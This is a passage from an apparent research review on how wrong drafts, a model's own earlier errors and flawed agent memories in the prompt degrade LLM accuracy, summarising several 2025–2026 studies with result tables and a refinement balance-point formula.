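1. Change the plus at the top of the tree to a division sign.
2. Delete the minus that joins 8 and 4.
3. Delete the 4, which leaves 8 × 6 ÷ 2.
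4. Insert a minus above the 2.
5. Insert the 4 beside the 2, to give 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2).

A model that keeps the shape of the draft and adjusts a sign or two will never reach this solution.

Across the models, answers written after reading a draft were on average significantly closer to that draft than answers written without one. The researchers found the same pattern when they put two drafts in the prompt and measured the distance to the nearer one, so adding a second attempt with a different structure did not remove the effect. The resemblance also remained when they deleted the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas, so that permission doesn't explain it.

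However, the average distance from the draft can fall either because the model adapts the draft a little in most attempts or because it copies the draft in some attempts and ignores it in the rest. Exact copies have a distance of zero, so they lower the average a lot. The average may also fall because the models gave more wrong answers after reading a draft, and wrong answers may resemble each other more than they resemble correct ones, since many are near misses of the same kind. Comparing only wrong answers from the two conditions would remove this last effect.

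### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

If models simply fail to notice that the draft is wrong, an error label should solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues wrote "INCORRECT" in capitals throughout the instructions and told the model not to copy the draft's final answer. They also went back to the unlabelled test and picked out the attempts in which the model had itself marked the draft as incorrect. These are the results for AIME 2025 with one draft:

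| Model | No draft | Unlabelled draft | Draft labelled incorrect | Draft the model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 34.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8% | 52.4% | 56.2% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 46.9% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 30.8% | 44.3% |

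The label helped the Nemotron and Qwen3 models but did not restore the accuracy they had with no draft. It made almost no difference to GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it in all four competitions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the label led it to concentrate on finding the error. Labelling a failed attempt at the same problem at least makes its wrong answer easy to avoid, whereas a label on a worked example of another problem concerns only the method.

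On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Nemotron-32B, for example, rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. The paper points out that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning, but another, simpler explanation is that each question has four options and the label rules one out. A strong model wrote the draft, so the draft's answer was probably the most tempting wrong option. GPQA also has four options, but there the label brought Nemotron-32B only to 64.9%, just below its 66.8% with no draft, so ruling out an option doesn't always make up for the harm from a wrong draft.

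The last column of the table shows the clearest contrast between the models. After rejecting the draft themselves, both Nemotron models scored higher on all four competitions than they had with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B still scored 9 to 24 points lower than it had with no draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in training, such as training on another model's reasoning, could be responsible, but they did not test this.

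These figures probably overstate every model's accuracy after it rejects a draft. A model that knows how to solve a problem is more likely to spot a wrong solution to it, so the attempts with a rejected draft include more of the easy cases. This selection could explain some or all of the Nemotron models' apparent gain. GPT-OSS-20B lost accuracy despite the selection, so its result is the best evidence in the study that a draft can do harm after the model has recognised it as wrong. But on MMLU-Redux and the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B did as well after rejecting a draft as with no draft.

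Checking hurt GPT-OSS-20B so much probably in large part because the model often failed to recognise the error in the draft. On AIME 2025 it was right in 43.3% of the attempts where it rejected the draft but in only 18.8% of all attempts. If both figures count every attempt equally, it rejected the draft in at most about 43% of them. The rest of the damage probably came from drafts that still influenced the model after it had rejected them.

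In the Game of 24, the model's next attempt generally still resembled the draft, even when the model had rejected that draft. Outright acceptance alone can't easily explain this, which supports the idea that a draft also shapes the next attempt in other ways. But resemblance is not always harmful, since GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on this puzzle did not change.

### Correct drafts and mixtures

A system that shows a model its earlier attempts will also show it correct ones, so Cheng and colleagues tested every mixture of correct and incorrect drafts, up to four in total. Accuracy fell sharply when all the drafts were wrong, and it fell further with each additional wrong draft. Correct drafts usually raised accuracy well above its level with no draft. But models could still do badly when wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B on GPQA and CRUXEval.

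Including a single correct draft in the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 51.9% to 73.6%. Even with a complete correct solution in the prompt, the model still gave a wrong answer in 26% of its attempts.

### Repeated refinement

In refinement, a common way to use drafts, the model repeatedly reads its own latest solution and writes a new one. Cheng and colleagues compared refinement with majority voting on GPT-OSS-20B and found that voting steadily improved the model's accuracy, while refinement gradually lowered it. The drafts were often correct, so the decline wasn't caused by showing the model only failed attempts.

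Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, where they had three Qwen3 models refine their solutions ten times on five sets of competition problems. Average accuracy rose from 34.8% to 39.7% for the 1.7B model, from 55.8% to 64.3% for the 4B model and from 60.1% to 66.3% for the 8B model. On two of the sets, the 4B model's fifth attempt was more accurate than a majority vote of ten, and reaching it took 69% fewer tokens. The researchers called the draft "a previous attempt", gave no hint whether it was right or wrong, and asked the model to solve the problem independently.

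Wu and colleagues use a simple calculation that helps to reconcile the two results. Let a be the current accuracy, f the fix rate (the chance that the model corrects a wrong draft), and b the break rate (the chance that it spoils a correct one). Then:

accuracy after one more round = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × f

If f and b stay constant, accuracy moves towards a balance point, where the model spoils as many correct answers as it fixes wrong ones:

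balance point = f ÷ (f + b)

Refinement improves accuracy if the model starts below this point and lowers it if the model starts above. The researchers measured both rates for four ways of presenting earlier work to the 4B model, which scored 53.8% on its first attempt:

| What the model reads before each new attempt | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy after ten refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its previous solution, presented neutrally | 3.8% | 2.0% | 63.6% |
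| Its previous solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.4% |
| Only the final answer of its previous solution | 7.0% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| A solution to an unrelated problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 50.6% |

The rates for neutral presentation give a balance point of about 66%, well above the starting accuracy. At those rates, accuracy would reach only about 59% after ten rounds, so the model presumably made most of its corrections in the early rounds. As with GPT-OSS-20B, telling the model to check the draft gave worse results than letting it decide what to do with the draft, but here the difference was only 3 points.

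These figures also show a sign of contextual drag. After a wrong draft, the model reached the right answer only 3.8% of the time, compared with 14.4% after an unrelated solution. This gap may arise partly because refinement soon corrects the easier errors and leaves the hard problems, but a factor of almost four suggests that wrong drafts held the model back. Refinement still helped overall because correct drafts had an even stronger effect, cutting the break rate from 13.8% to 2.0%. This also explains how Qwen3-8B, which appears in both studies, could lose 25 points on AIME 2025 when it read only wrong drafts but gain from refining its own attempts, most of which were correct.

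The formula, applied to Cheng and colleagues' data, explains why GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell. On AIME 2025, its fix rate with one draft was 18.8% and its break rate was 26.4%, which puts the balance point at about 41%. The model scored 51.9% with no draft, so one round of refinement would lower its accuracy to about 47%. This estimate is rough because the drafts used to measure these rates came from stronger models. The formula also predicts a decline for the other three competitions.

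### Trying again without looking

When a program fails its tests, the draft is known to be wrong. There is no correct answer to preserve, so there is less reason to show the model the draft. Most studies in which a model repairs its failed program compare repair with making no second attempt, so they credit the feedback with gains that may come from trying again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used a better baseline, giving the model the original task again without mentioning the failure.

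The experiment used 378 short Python tasks and small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing code. Each had up to eight retries, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed:

| What the model reads before a retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and its test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
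| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they never saw their failed program, and the 7B model did about equally well either way. Giving the models test results had no measurable benefit over telling them only that the program had failed. When the models saw their program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, versus 2% to 14% when they did not. Verma also put solved programs for other tasks in the prompt, which had no measurable effect on accuracy, so the harm came from the model's own failed attempt and not from a longer prompt.

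Verma found the same penalty in a second family of models and concluded that it shrinks as models become more capable, with a correlation of 0.96 across six configurations. Part of that correlation comes from how the penalty is calculated. It is averaged over all 378 tasks, but a model retries only the tasks it fails, and weaker models fail more of them. Dividing by the share of failed tasks gives a penalty of about 17 points for the 1.3B-parameter model (the weakest) and the 3B model, and about 7 points for the 7B model. The penalty still tends to shrink as models become more capable, but much less regularly.

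Feedback did help in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B (with its long chain of thought switched off) and Olmo-3-7B. When the prompt contained a wrong previous answer, the models repeated it 62.8% of the time on average. Adding feedback on that answer reduced this to 35.9%. The feedback was only a verdict of right or wrong for mathematics, but it included the failed tests for code.

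The researchers then gave the models 24 attempts at each problem and cleared the earlier attempt from the prompt every five steps to keep the model from getting stuck on one approach. Qwen3-8B solved 80.8% of the problems this way, against 77.4% with independent attempts, and Olmo-3-7B solved 84.5% against 78.2%. Without the regular restarts, both models solved fewer problems. The method appears to keep the benefit of feedback while limiting how long any one failure can mislead the model.

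Keeping some record of a failed attempt may also help with larger programming jobs, because the first attempt can uncover facts about the code that a fresh attempt would have to find again. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) examines 181 failed attempts to fix real bugs in Python projects. Across variations of the analysis, most estimates of the gain from keeping a record were between 5 and 13 percentage points, although the gain did not appear in every batch of tasks.

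Models can repeat themselves even when they get exact feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised texts to meet requirements such as an exact length. Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained at least one draft that repeated an earlier one word for word. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often revision fails.

Deleting the failed attempt and retrying can also fail, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out in a study of small models that call software tools. If the model always picks its most likely output, the same prompt will produce the same mistake. A retry without the failed attempt therefore needs either some randomness or some other change to the prompt. For this reason, Verma let the models choose their words with some randomness.

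### Cleaning up the draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to keep what is useful in a draft and remove the rest. In the first, the model revises the draft, then solves the problem with the revised version in its prompt. The second takes three steps:

1. The model reads only the problem and writes a general plan, with no calculations or answer.
2. It compares the draft with the plan and keeps only the steps that are correct and useful.
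3. It solves the problem with those steps in the prompt instead of the full draft.

Neither method asks the model to check the draft in the final step, so the fair comparison is with an unmodified draft and no checking instruction:

| Task and model | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
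| GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| GPQA, Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 39.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |

On GPQA, filtering recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and revision recovered much less. The researchers think this is because the draft influences the model as it revises, while the plan it uses for filtering comes from a prompt without the draft. Filtering should also remove the wrong final answer, which is the easiest thing to copy on a multiple-choice question. Filtering was less reliable elsewhere. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B scored 70.6% with no draft and 39.1% with a filtered one.

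Both methods at least double the computation, and revision in effect gives the model two tries at the problem. A user who knows that a draft is wrong could use the same computation to generate two or three fresh attempts and take a vote. Apart from a few results, such as Nemotron-32B's 92.0%, the figures give little reason to expect a cleaned-up wrong draft to do better than a vote on fresh attempts.

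### Training a model to start afresh

The remaining remedy is to fine-tune the model. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with a correct draft and half with an incorrect one. For each incorrect draft, they joined two pieces of the model's own reasoning, one that checked the draft and correctly rejected it and one that solved the problem in a separate session without the draft. Each example with a correct draft contained reasoning that checked the draft, approved it and reused its answer. This training should have taught the model to reuse a draft's answer only when the draft was correct.

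The table shows its accuracy before and after this training. The balance points come from applying Wu and colleagues' formula to the other columns:

| Competition | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after | Balance point, before | Balance point, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% | 39% | 45% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% | 41% | 29% |
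| HMMT 2024 | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% | 31% | 26% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% | 48% | 35% |

Training reduced the harm from wrong drafts, substantially on AIME 2024 and slightly on the other three sets, but it lowered the model's score by 22 to 28 points when the draft was correct. It also lowered the balance point on three of the four sets, so repeated refinement would probably leave the trained model performing worse than the original. The trained model would suit a system that shows it only drafts known to have failed, although such a system could leave those drafts out instead.

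With wrong drafts in the prompt, reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The fine-tuning raised it more on three of the four sets and by the same amount on AIME 2025. Cheng and colleagues point out that this reward never directly trains the model to abandon a line of reasoning after it finds an error.

They describe the cost of fine-tuning as a trade-off: a model that starts over more readily makes less use of good drafts. That explains only part of the results. With a correct draft, the trained model scored roughly what the original had scored with no draft, as if it had ignored the draft and started over. If it had done the same with wrong drafts, it would have scored about 52% on AIME 2025, but it scored 20.7%. Even when it marked the draft as incorrect, it scored only 38.7% on AIME 2025, slightly less than before the training.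 On AIME 2024, however, it scored 52.9% in such attempts, about the same as the original model with no draft.

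## Whose mistake it is and how often it appears

Nam and colleagues put wrong answers either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier turns. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as seven small open-weight models. Many of their prompts show only an answer, so the model has no faulty reasoning to follow, as it would if it read a full failed draft.

### The user's error and the model's own

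The first test used 43 problems about the intersections and orientations of common shapes, all with numerical answers. Each model tried each problem 50 times. The wrong answer in the prompt was the model's most common mistake on that problem, or a random whole number if the model never made one. When the error came from the user, it appeared once, after the question. When it came from the model, the researchers wrote two earlier exchanges in which the user asked the question and the assistant gave the wrong answer, and then had the user ask again.

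| Model | No wrong answer | User's error, shown once | Model's error, shown twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 68.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 41.3% | 38.1% |

The paper reports average relative falls of 39% for user errors and 37% for the model's own, or about 22 and 20 percentage points. The averages are similar, but Sonnet 4.6 lost 16 points to the user's error and only 5 to its own. The comparison doesn't clearly show which source does more harm, because the model's error appeared twice and the user's only once.

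With the error, two of the three models still tended to do best on the problems they solved most often without it (correlations between 0.52 and 0.74). GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without the error hardly predicted its accuracy with it (correlations of 0.13 and 0.22). Nam and colleagues conclude that being good at a problem gives a model little protection from the error, but this is true only of GPT-4.1.

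For the coding test, the researchers gave each model 50 programming problems, chosen from a set of 511, that it had failed on its first try. Accuracy fell by an average of 45% when the user suggested a wrong program once, compared with 36% when the same kind of error filled five earlier assistant turns. These losses apply to problems that a model finds hard, and because each model had its own 50, the scores can't be used to rank the models.

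On questions of opinion, the pattern reversed, and the models were swayed more by their own supposed statements than by the user's. They answered yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that colleges should pay their athletes. With nothing else in the prompt, they departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user strongly supported the opposite view and to 28% when two earlier turns attributed to the model had stated it. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 40% of cases after its own supposed statements and in 25% after the user's, although it had resisted its own errors better in the spatial problems.

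A model's earlier answer can affect its answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and measured how this changed the odds of a yes to another question about chess. The first answer shifted the second in all 22 open-weight models, though nothing in the prompt asked for consistency. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activations eliminated at least 83% of the effect. But in the main version of the test, the model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey, so it should be consistent, because the first answer is evidence about which adult it is playing. Armstrong also didn't test the effect of putting the first answer in the user's turn, so the experiment can't show that a model's own words influence it more than the same words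 from a user.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did make that comparison, with identical errors in both places. In one example the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. Tsui calculates a "blind spot" for each model:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) ÷ (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in accuracy. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. These models were much worse at correcting errors in their own text than in the user's. In mathematics, however, Nam and colleagues found similar losses from both kinds of error.

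The two experiments differ in what happens after the error. Tsui places the model's error in a turn the model is still writing, so the model has to interrupt itself. The user's error comes in a finished message, and the model replies in a new turn. In the experiment by Nam and colleagues, the model always gets a new turn because the user asks the question again. Much of the blind spot may therefore come from the lack of a new turn rather than from who made the mistake. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two explanations.

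Inserted errors may also exaggerate the gap. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They had probably made most of the mistakes they missed because they lacked the knowledge to avoid them.

### One mistake or five

To study repetition, Nam and colleagues gave three small models six sets of multiple-choice questions, three on science and other academic subjects and three on social situations. They chose one of the wrong options at random and showed it in one to five earlier assistant turns, or once as the user's suggestion. These are the average scores:

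| Model | No wrong answer | User's error, once | Model's error, once | Model's error, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 28.2% | 48.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 49.3% |

The model lost between 10% and 41% of its clean-baseline accuracy after one mistake of its own (the paper rounds the upper figure up to 42%), and between 24% and 62% after five. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of repetitions grew.

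The table also allows a fairer comparison of the two sources, since each error appears once. On average, the user's error harmed all three models more than a single error of their own. It harmed Qwen3-4B about as much as five of the model's own errors. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B's own error did more harm. The model scored 40.9% with no wrong answer, 36.4% after the user's error and 22.2% after a single error of its own.

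Some of the largest losses came on tests that left the models no room to reason. Two of the social tests limited them to 8 or 16 tokens, enough for little more than an answer. After five mistakes, Qwen3-4B lost 12 points on one of these tests and 32 on the other, compared with 2 points on each of two academic tests that allowed up to 2,048 tokens. But it lost 26 points on GPQA, which had the same 2,048-token limit, so room to reason prevented large losses only on questions the model could already answer fairly well.

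Nam and colleagues also measured the repeat share, the share of wrong answers that match the one in the prompt, for seven small models on GPQA:

| Model | User's error, once | Model's error, twice | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.4% | 45.4% | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.1% | 69.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.2% | 58.4% | 65.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.5% | 67.1% | 82.7% | 90.0% |
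| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 66.5% | 79.8% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 64.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 93.8% |

With three wrong options per question, chance alone would give about 33%, so Gemma-2-2B's 35% after a user error is close to chance. A simple correction makes the shares easier to interpret. Suppose that a fraction c of the wrong answers are copies and that the rest match the prompt only by luck. Then:

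share = c + (1 − c) ÷ 3, so c = (3 × share − 1) ÷ 2

By this estimate, Gemma-2-2B copied about 3% of its wrong answers from the user but about 91% from five earlier turns of its own. Qwen3-4B copied about 20% from the user and 86% from its own five turns. Qwen2.5-3B copied more from the user (84%) than from itself (48%). Evidently, models differ in which source they copy more, and an average over models will hide this.

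Copying also explains most of Qwen3-4B's drop in accuracy. After five mistakes, it answered 85% of the GPQA questions wrongly, and 90% of those answers matched the wrong answer shown in the prompt. It therefore gave the displayed wrong answer to about 77% of all questions, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

Repetition seems to have a similar effect whether the repeated answer is right or wrong. The researchers measured how much a model's answers varied over 50 attempts, using entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always picks the same option and 2 bits if it picks all four equally often. For Gemma-2-2B, entropy fell from 0.89 bits with no earlier answers in the prompt to 0.14 after five identical wrong answers and 0.09 after five identical correct ones. When the same question and reply appear five times in a row, the most plausible continuation is the same reply, which a model can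 produce by copying.

A model can still copy an approach while fixing a mistake in it. In another coding test, Nam and colleagues showed models a working solution written in an unusual style, to see whether it would replace their own. In one problem, no model used recursion (a function that calls itself) in any of 50 attempts. After a user suggested a recursive program, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 used recursion every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13 times. The suggested program, as printed in the paper, calls its own function by the wrong name. In the printed reply, Sonnet 4.6 kept the recursion and corrected the name. This kind of mistake is easy to notice because it would make the program crash.

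### Training on synthetic errors

Nam and colleagues tried to make the three small models more robust by adding wrong answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The models received a reward only for a correct final answer, so copying the error earned nothing. They trained one version of each model on science questions and another on social reasoning, then tested each version on new questions of the same kind and on two other sets.

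The right comparison is with a model that had the same training without the added errors. Averaged over the three models and both subjects, the scores on prompts containing wrong answers were:

| Wrong answer in the test prompt | No extra training | Ordinary training | Training with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In three earlier assistant turns | 37.5% | 40.9% | 56.4% |
| In the user's message | 33.1% | 32.6% | 52.2% |

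Ordinary training hardly helped, while training with errors raised scores by 15 to 20 points. The paper reports relative gains of 43% for the model's own errors and 60% for the user's. Its printed scores match the 60% figure but give a gain of about 38% for the model's own errors. Direct preference optimization, a second method that teaches a model to prefer correct responses to wrong ones, also did better with added errors, but its gains were smaller.

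About a fifth of the gain on user errors comes from one case where ordinary training failed. That training lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 72% to 14% on the science questions with a user's error, which made the other method look unusually good by comparison. The benefits were also uneven. Qwen3-4B improved by about 18 points on average in social reasoning when the errors were its own, but its GPQA score rose only from 16.2% to 17.7%, far below the 40.9% it reached with no wrong answer in the prompt.

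By contrast, training raised Gemma-2-2B's GPQA score with three wrong turns in the prompt from 4.0% to 33.8%. The untrained model scored only 13.6% even with a clean prompt, which is worse than guessing, so the training must have taught it more than to ignore errors. It may have learned how to present an answer, or it may have learned to rule out whatever answer the prompt contained, since guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%. A model that did the latter would also reject correct suggestions, which a test containing only wrong ones can't detect.

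The training didn't reliably improve self-correction. In a separate test, each model answered a question three times, reading its earlier answers but getting no feedback. On GPQA, both Qwen models ended about 1 point ahead of the versions with ordinary training, a difference of two questions out of 198. Gemma-2-2B ended 8 points ahead. On a set of social questions, the differences were between 0 and 2 points. Nam and colleagues explain that the training restores an ability that a bad prompt had suppressed. When a model fails by itself, it may lack the ability.

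### A long history of small errors

In the tests described so far, the earlier mistake is a wrong answer to the same question the model has to solve. During a long task, the model's history instead contains answers to earlier steps, which the model can't simply repeat. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked whether mistakes in those steps make new mistakes more likely.

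Their task needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth 12, the model should answer 52. The researchers score each update separately, so they don't count an earlier error again. If the model's total is wrongly 45 and it then answers 57, it gets credit for the new step.

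If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate at every step should have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this first test, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns, so its accuracy per step must have declined.

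Longer prompts could explain that decline, so Sinha and colleagues kept the history about the same length and varied the share of errors in it by replacing the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was highest when all the earlier answers were correct and fell consistently as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. Codex similarly wrote worse code after buggy examples.

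Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they got worse as the researchers added errors. Asking models to write out their steps didn't prevent this, even when the artificial history contained matching steps.

Extended thinking prevented earlier errors from lowering the accuracy of Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, they were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for a correct answer instead of a plausible continuation. The chat format also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. Its new thinking didn't refer back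 to its earlier answers, which may be why errors in them did no harm.

This result doesn't show that thinking protects a model from every earlier mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro also thinks before it answers, although Nam and colleagues limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens, and it lost 24 to 27 points on the spatial problems. Reasoning models also lost accuracy after reading failed drafts. In the spatial problems, the wrong answer was a possible answer to the question the model was solving. A model is less likely to reuse an old total in the addition task, because that total can't be the answer to the new turn.

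Telling the models to check their earlier work was less effective. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps did better at first, but their accuracy later collapsed as the checks filled up the prompt. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because the prompt contained fewer of its mistakes. That suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but an agent that needs a fact from turn 3 would lose it.

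Ordinary conversations may need less history than one would expect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that, in real conversations with four models, response quality often stayed about the same when one-sentence summaries replaced the assistant's earlier replies, or when the prompt kept only the latest exchange. Either change cut the prompt to about an eighth of its length. In 36.4% of the later turns, the user's message made sense without any history. Removing the assistant's replies also removes errors that could carry over into later replies, a problem the paper calls context pollution.

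It is less certain whether self-conditioning causes many failures in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs by agents (models that act over many steps) and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures in three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that repeats a failed search may be following its own history, or it may be unable to produce a better alternative. Nobody reran these tasks with the errors removed from the history, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

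### Flawed records in an agent's memory

Some agents save their completed tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as demonstrations for a new task, so an error can recur long after the conversation in which it first occurred. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three such agents, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans short routes for a car, and one identifies attacks on networked devices.

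Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored records. The researchers compared a fixed memory with three rules for adding new ones:

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the known answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

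Storing everything gave worse results than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. Strict selection gave the best results, even though it kept fewer records than storing everything did (1,012 instead of 2,411 for hospital records). In practice, someone would have to check each result, because a working agent doesn't know the answers in advance.

Xiong and colleagues describe a tendency they call experience-following: the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. This alone is weak evidence of imitation, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. More convincing is a second test, in which the driving agent retrieved the same records but with correct routes in place of the stored ones. Performance improved at once, so the errors in the records had been hurting it. When the agent stored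 everything, the gap between the two versions widened as it worked through more tasks. Its flawed routes went back into memory and served as examples for later tasks.

Deleting records can help if the agent has a reliable way to judge them. The researchers removed any record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When they checked results against the known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because it deleted good records along with bad ones.

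Many agents also store general rules that they derive from past tasks. Ruhan Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a wrong rule can spread further than a wrong record. The agent follows the rule, its actions become part of a new record, and it may later derive the same wrong rule from that record. Deleting the original rule doesn't break this cycle, because the records it influenced remain.

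Their remedy is to keep the records but write new advice for each task and discard it afterwards. They tested this with three models on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The average success rate was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only records and 49.0% for one that stored only rules. In a more direct comparison, two versions of the agent used fresh advice, but one discarded it and the other saved it for later. Discarding it raised the success rate of Llama-4-Scout on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%. The gains in the other three comparisons were between 3 and 12 percentage points.

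These results show that saved rules can do harm, but not that errors in them are the main cause, because a rule can be correct for the task that produced it and useless for the next one. Ruhan Wang and colleagues found that rules associated with poor results tended to have similar predecessors. This fits their account, but they describe it as an association, not proof. Even with their remedy, bad advice can influence a run before the agent discards it, and its effects can persist because the agent keeps the record of that run.

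## Examples labelled, explained or corrected

People who know that a solution is wrong can label it as wrong, put a correct solution beside it or explain the mistake. In experiments with demonstrations, wrong solutions treated this way were often harmless or even useful. But Cheng and colleagues found that drafts labelled as incorrect usually lowered accuracy. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different baselines and had the model do different things with the error.

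### Four ways to show one mistake

Suppose the model has to solve 26 + 58, and the prompt uses 47 + 38 as a demonstration:

| Format | What the demonstration contains |
|---|---|
| Correct solution alone | "7 + 8 = 15. Write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is 85." |
| Wrong solution with an error label | "Wrong answer: 7 + 8 = 15. Write 5. 4 + 3 = 7. The answer is 75." |
| Contrastive pair | The labelled wrong solution, followed by the correct one |
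| Contrastive pair with an explanation | The same pair, with a sentence in between: "The wrong answer leaves out the 1 carried from the units." |

On the Bayesian account, labelling an answer of 75 as wrong changes what the example is evidence for, so it no longer suggests that the task is to drop the carry. The label doesn't show what to do instead, but pairing the wrong solution with a correct one does, and the model can find the missing carry by comparing the two. An explanation points out the missing carry, so the model doesn't have to make that comparison itself.

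### Pairs with and without explanations

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested all of these formats except the labelled wrong solution alone. They used seven models, all now dated, and eight demonstrations per prompt. The wrong solutions came from weaker models, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations. The test problems came from GSM8K and ASDiv (school word problems), AQuA (algebra from graduate admissions tests) and PRM800K (competition mathematics). These are the average scores on new problems across the seven models:

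| Dataset | Correct solutions alone | Pairs with explanations | Pairs without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.4% | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| ASDiv | 82.3% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| AQuA | 36.6% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
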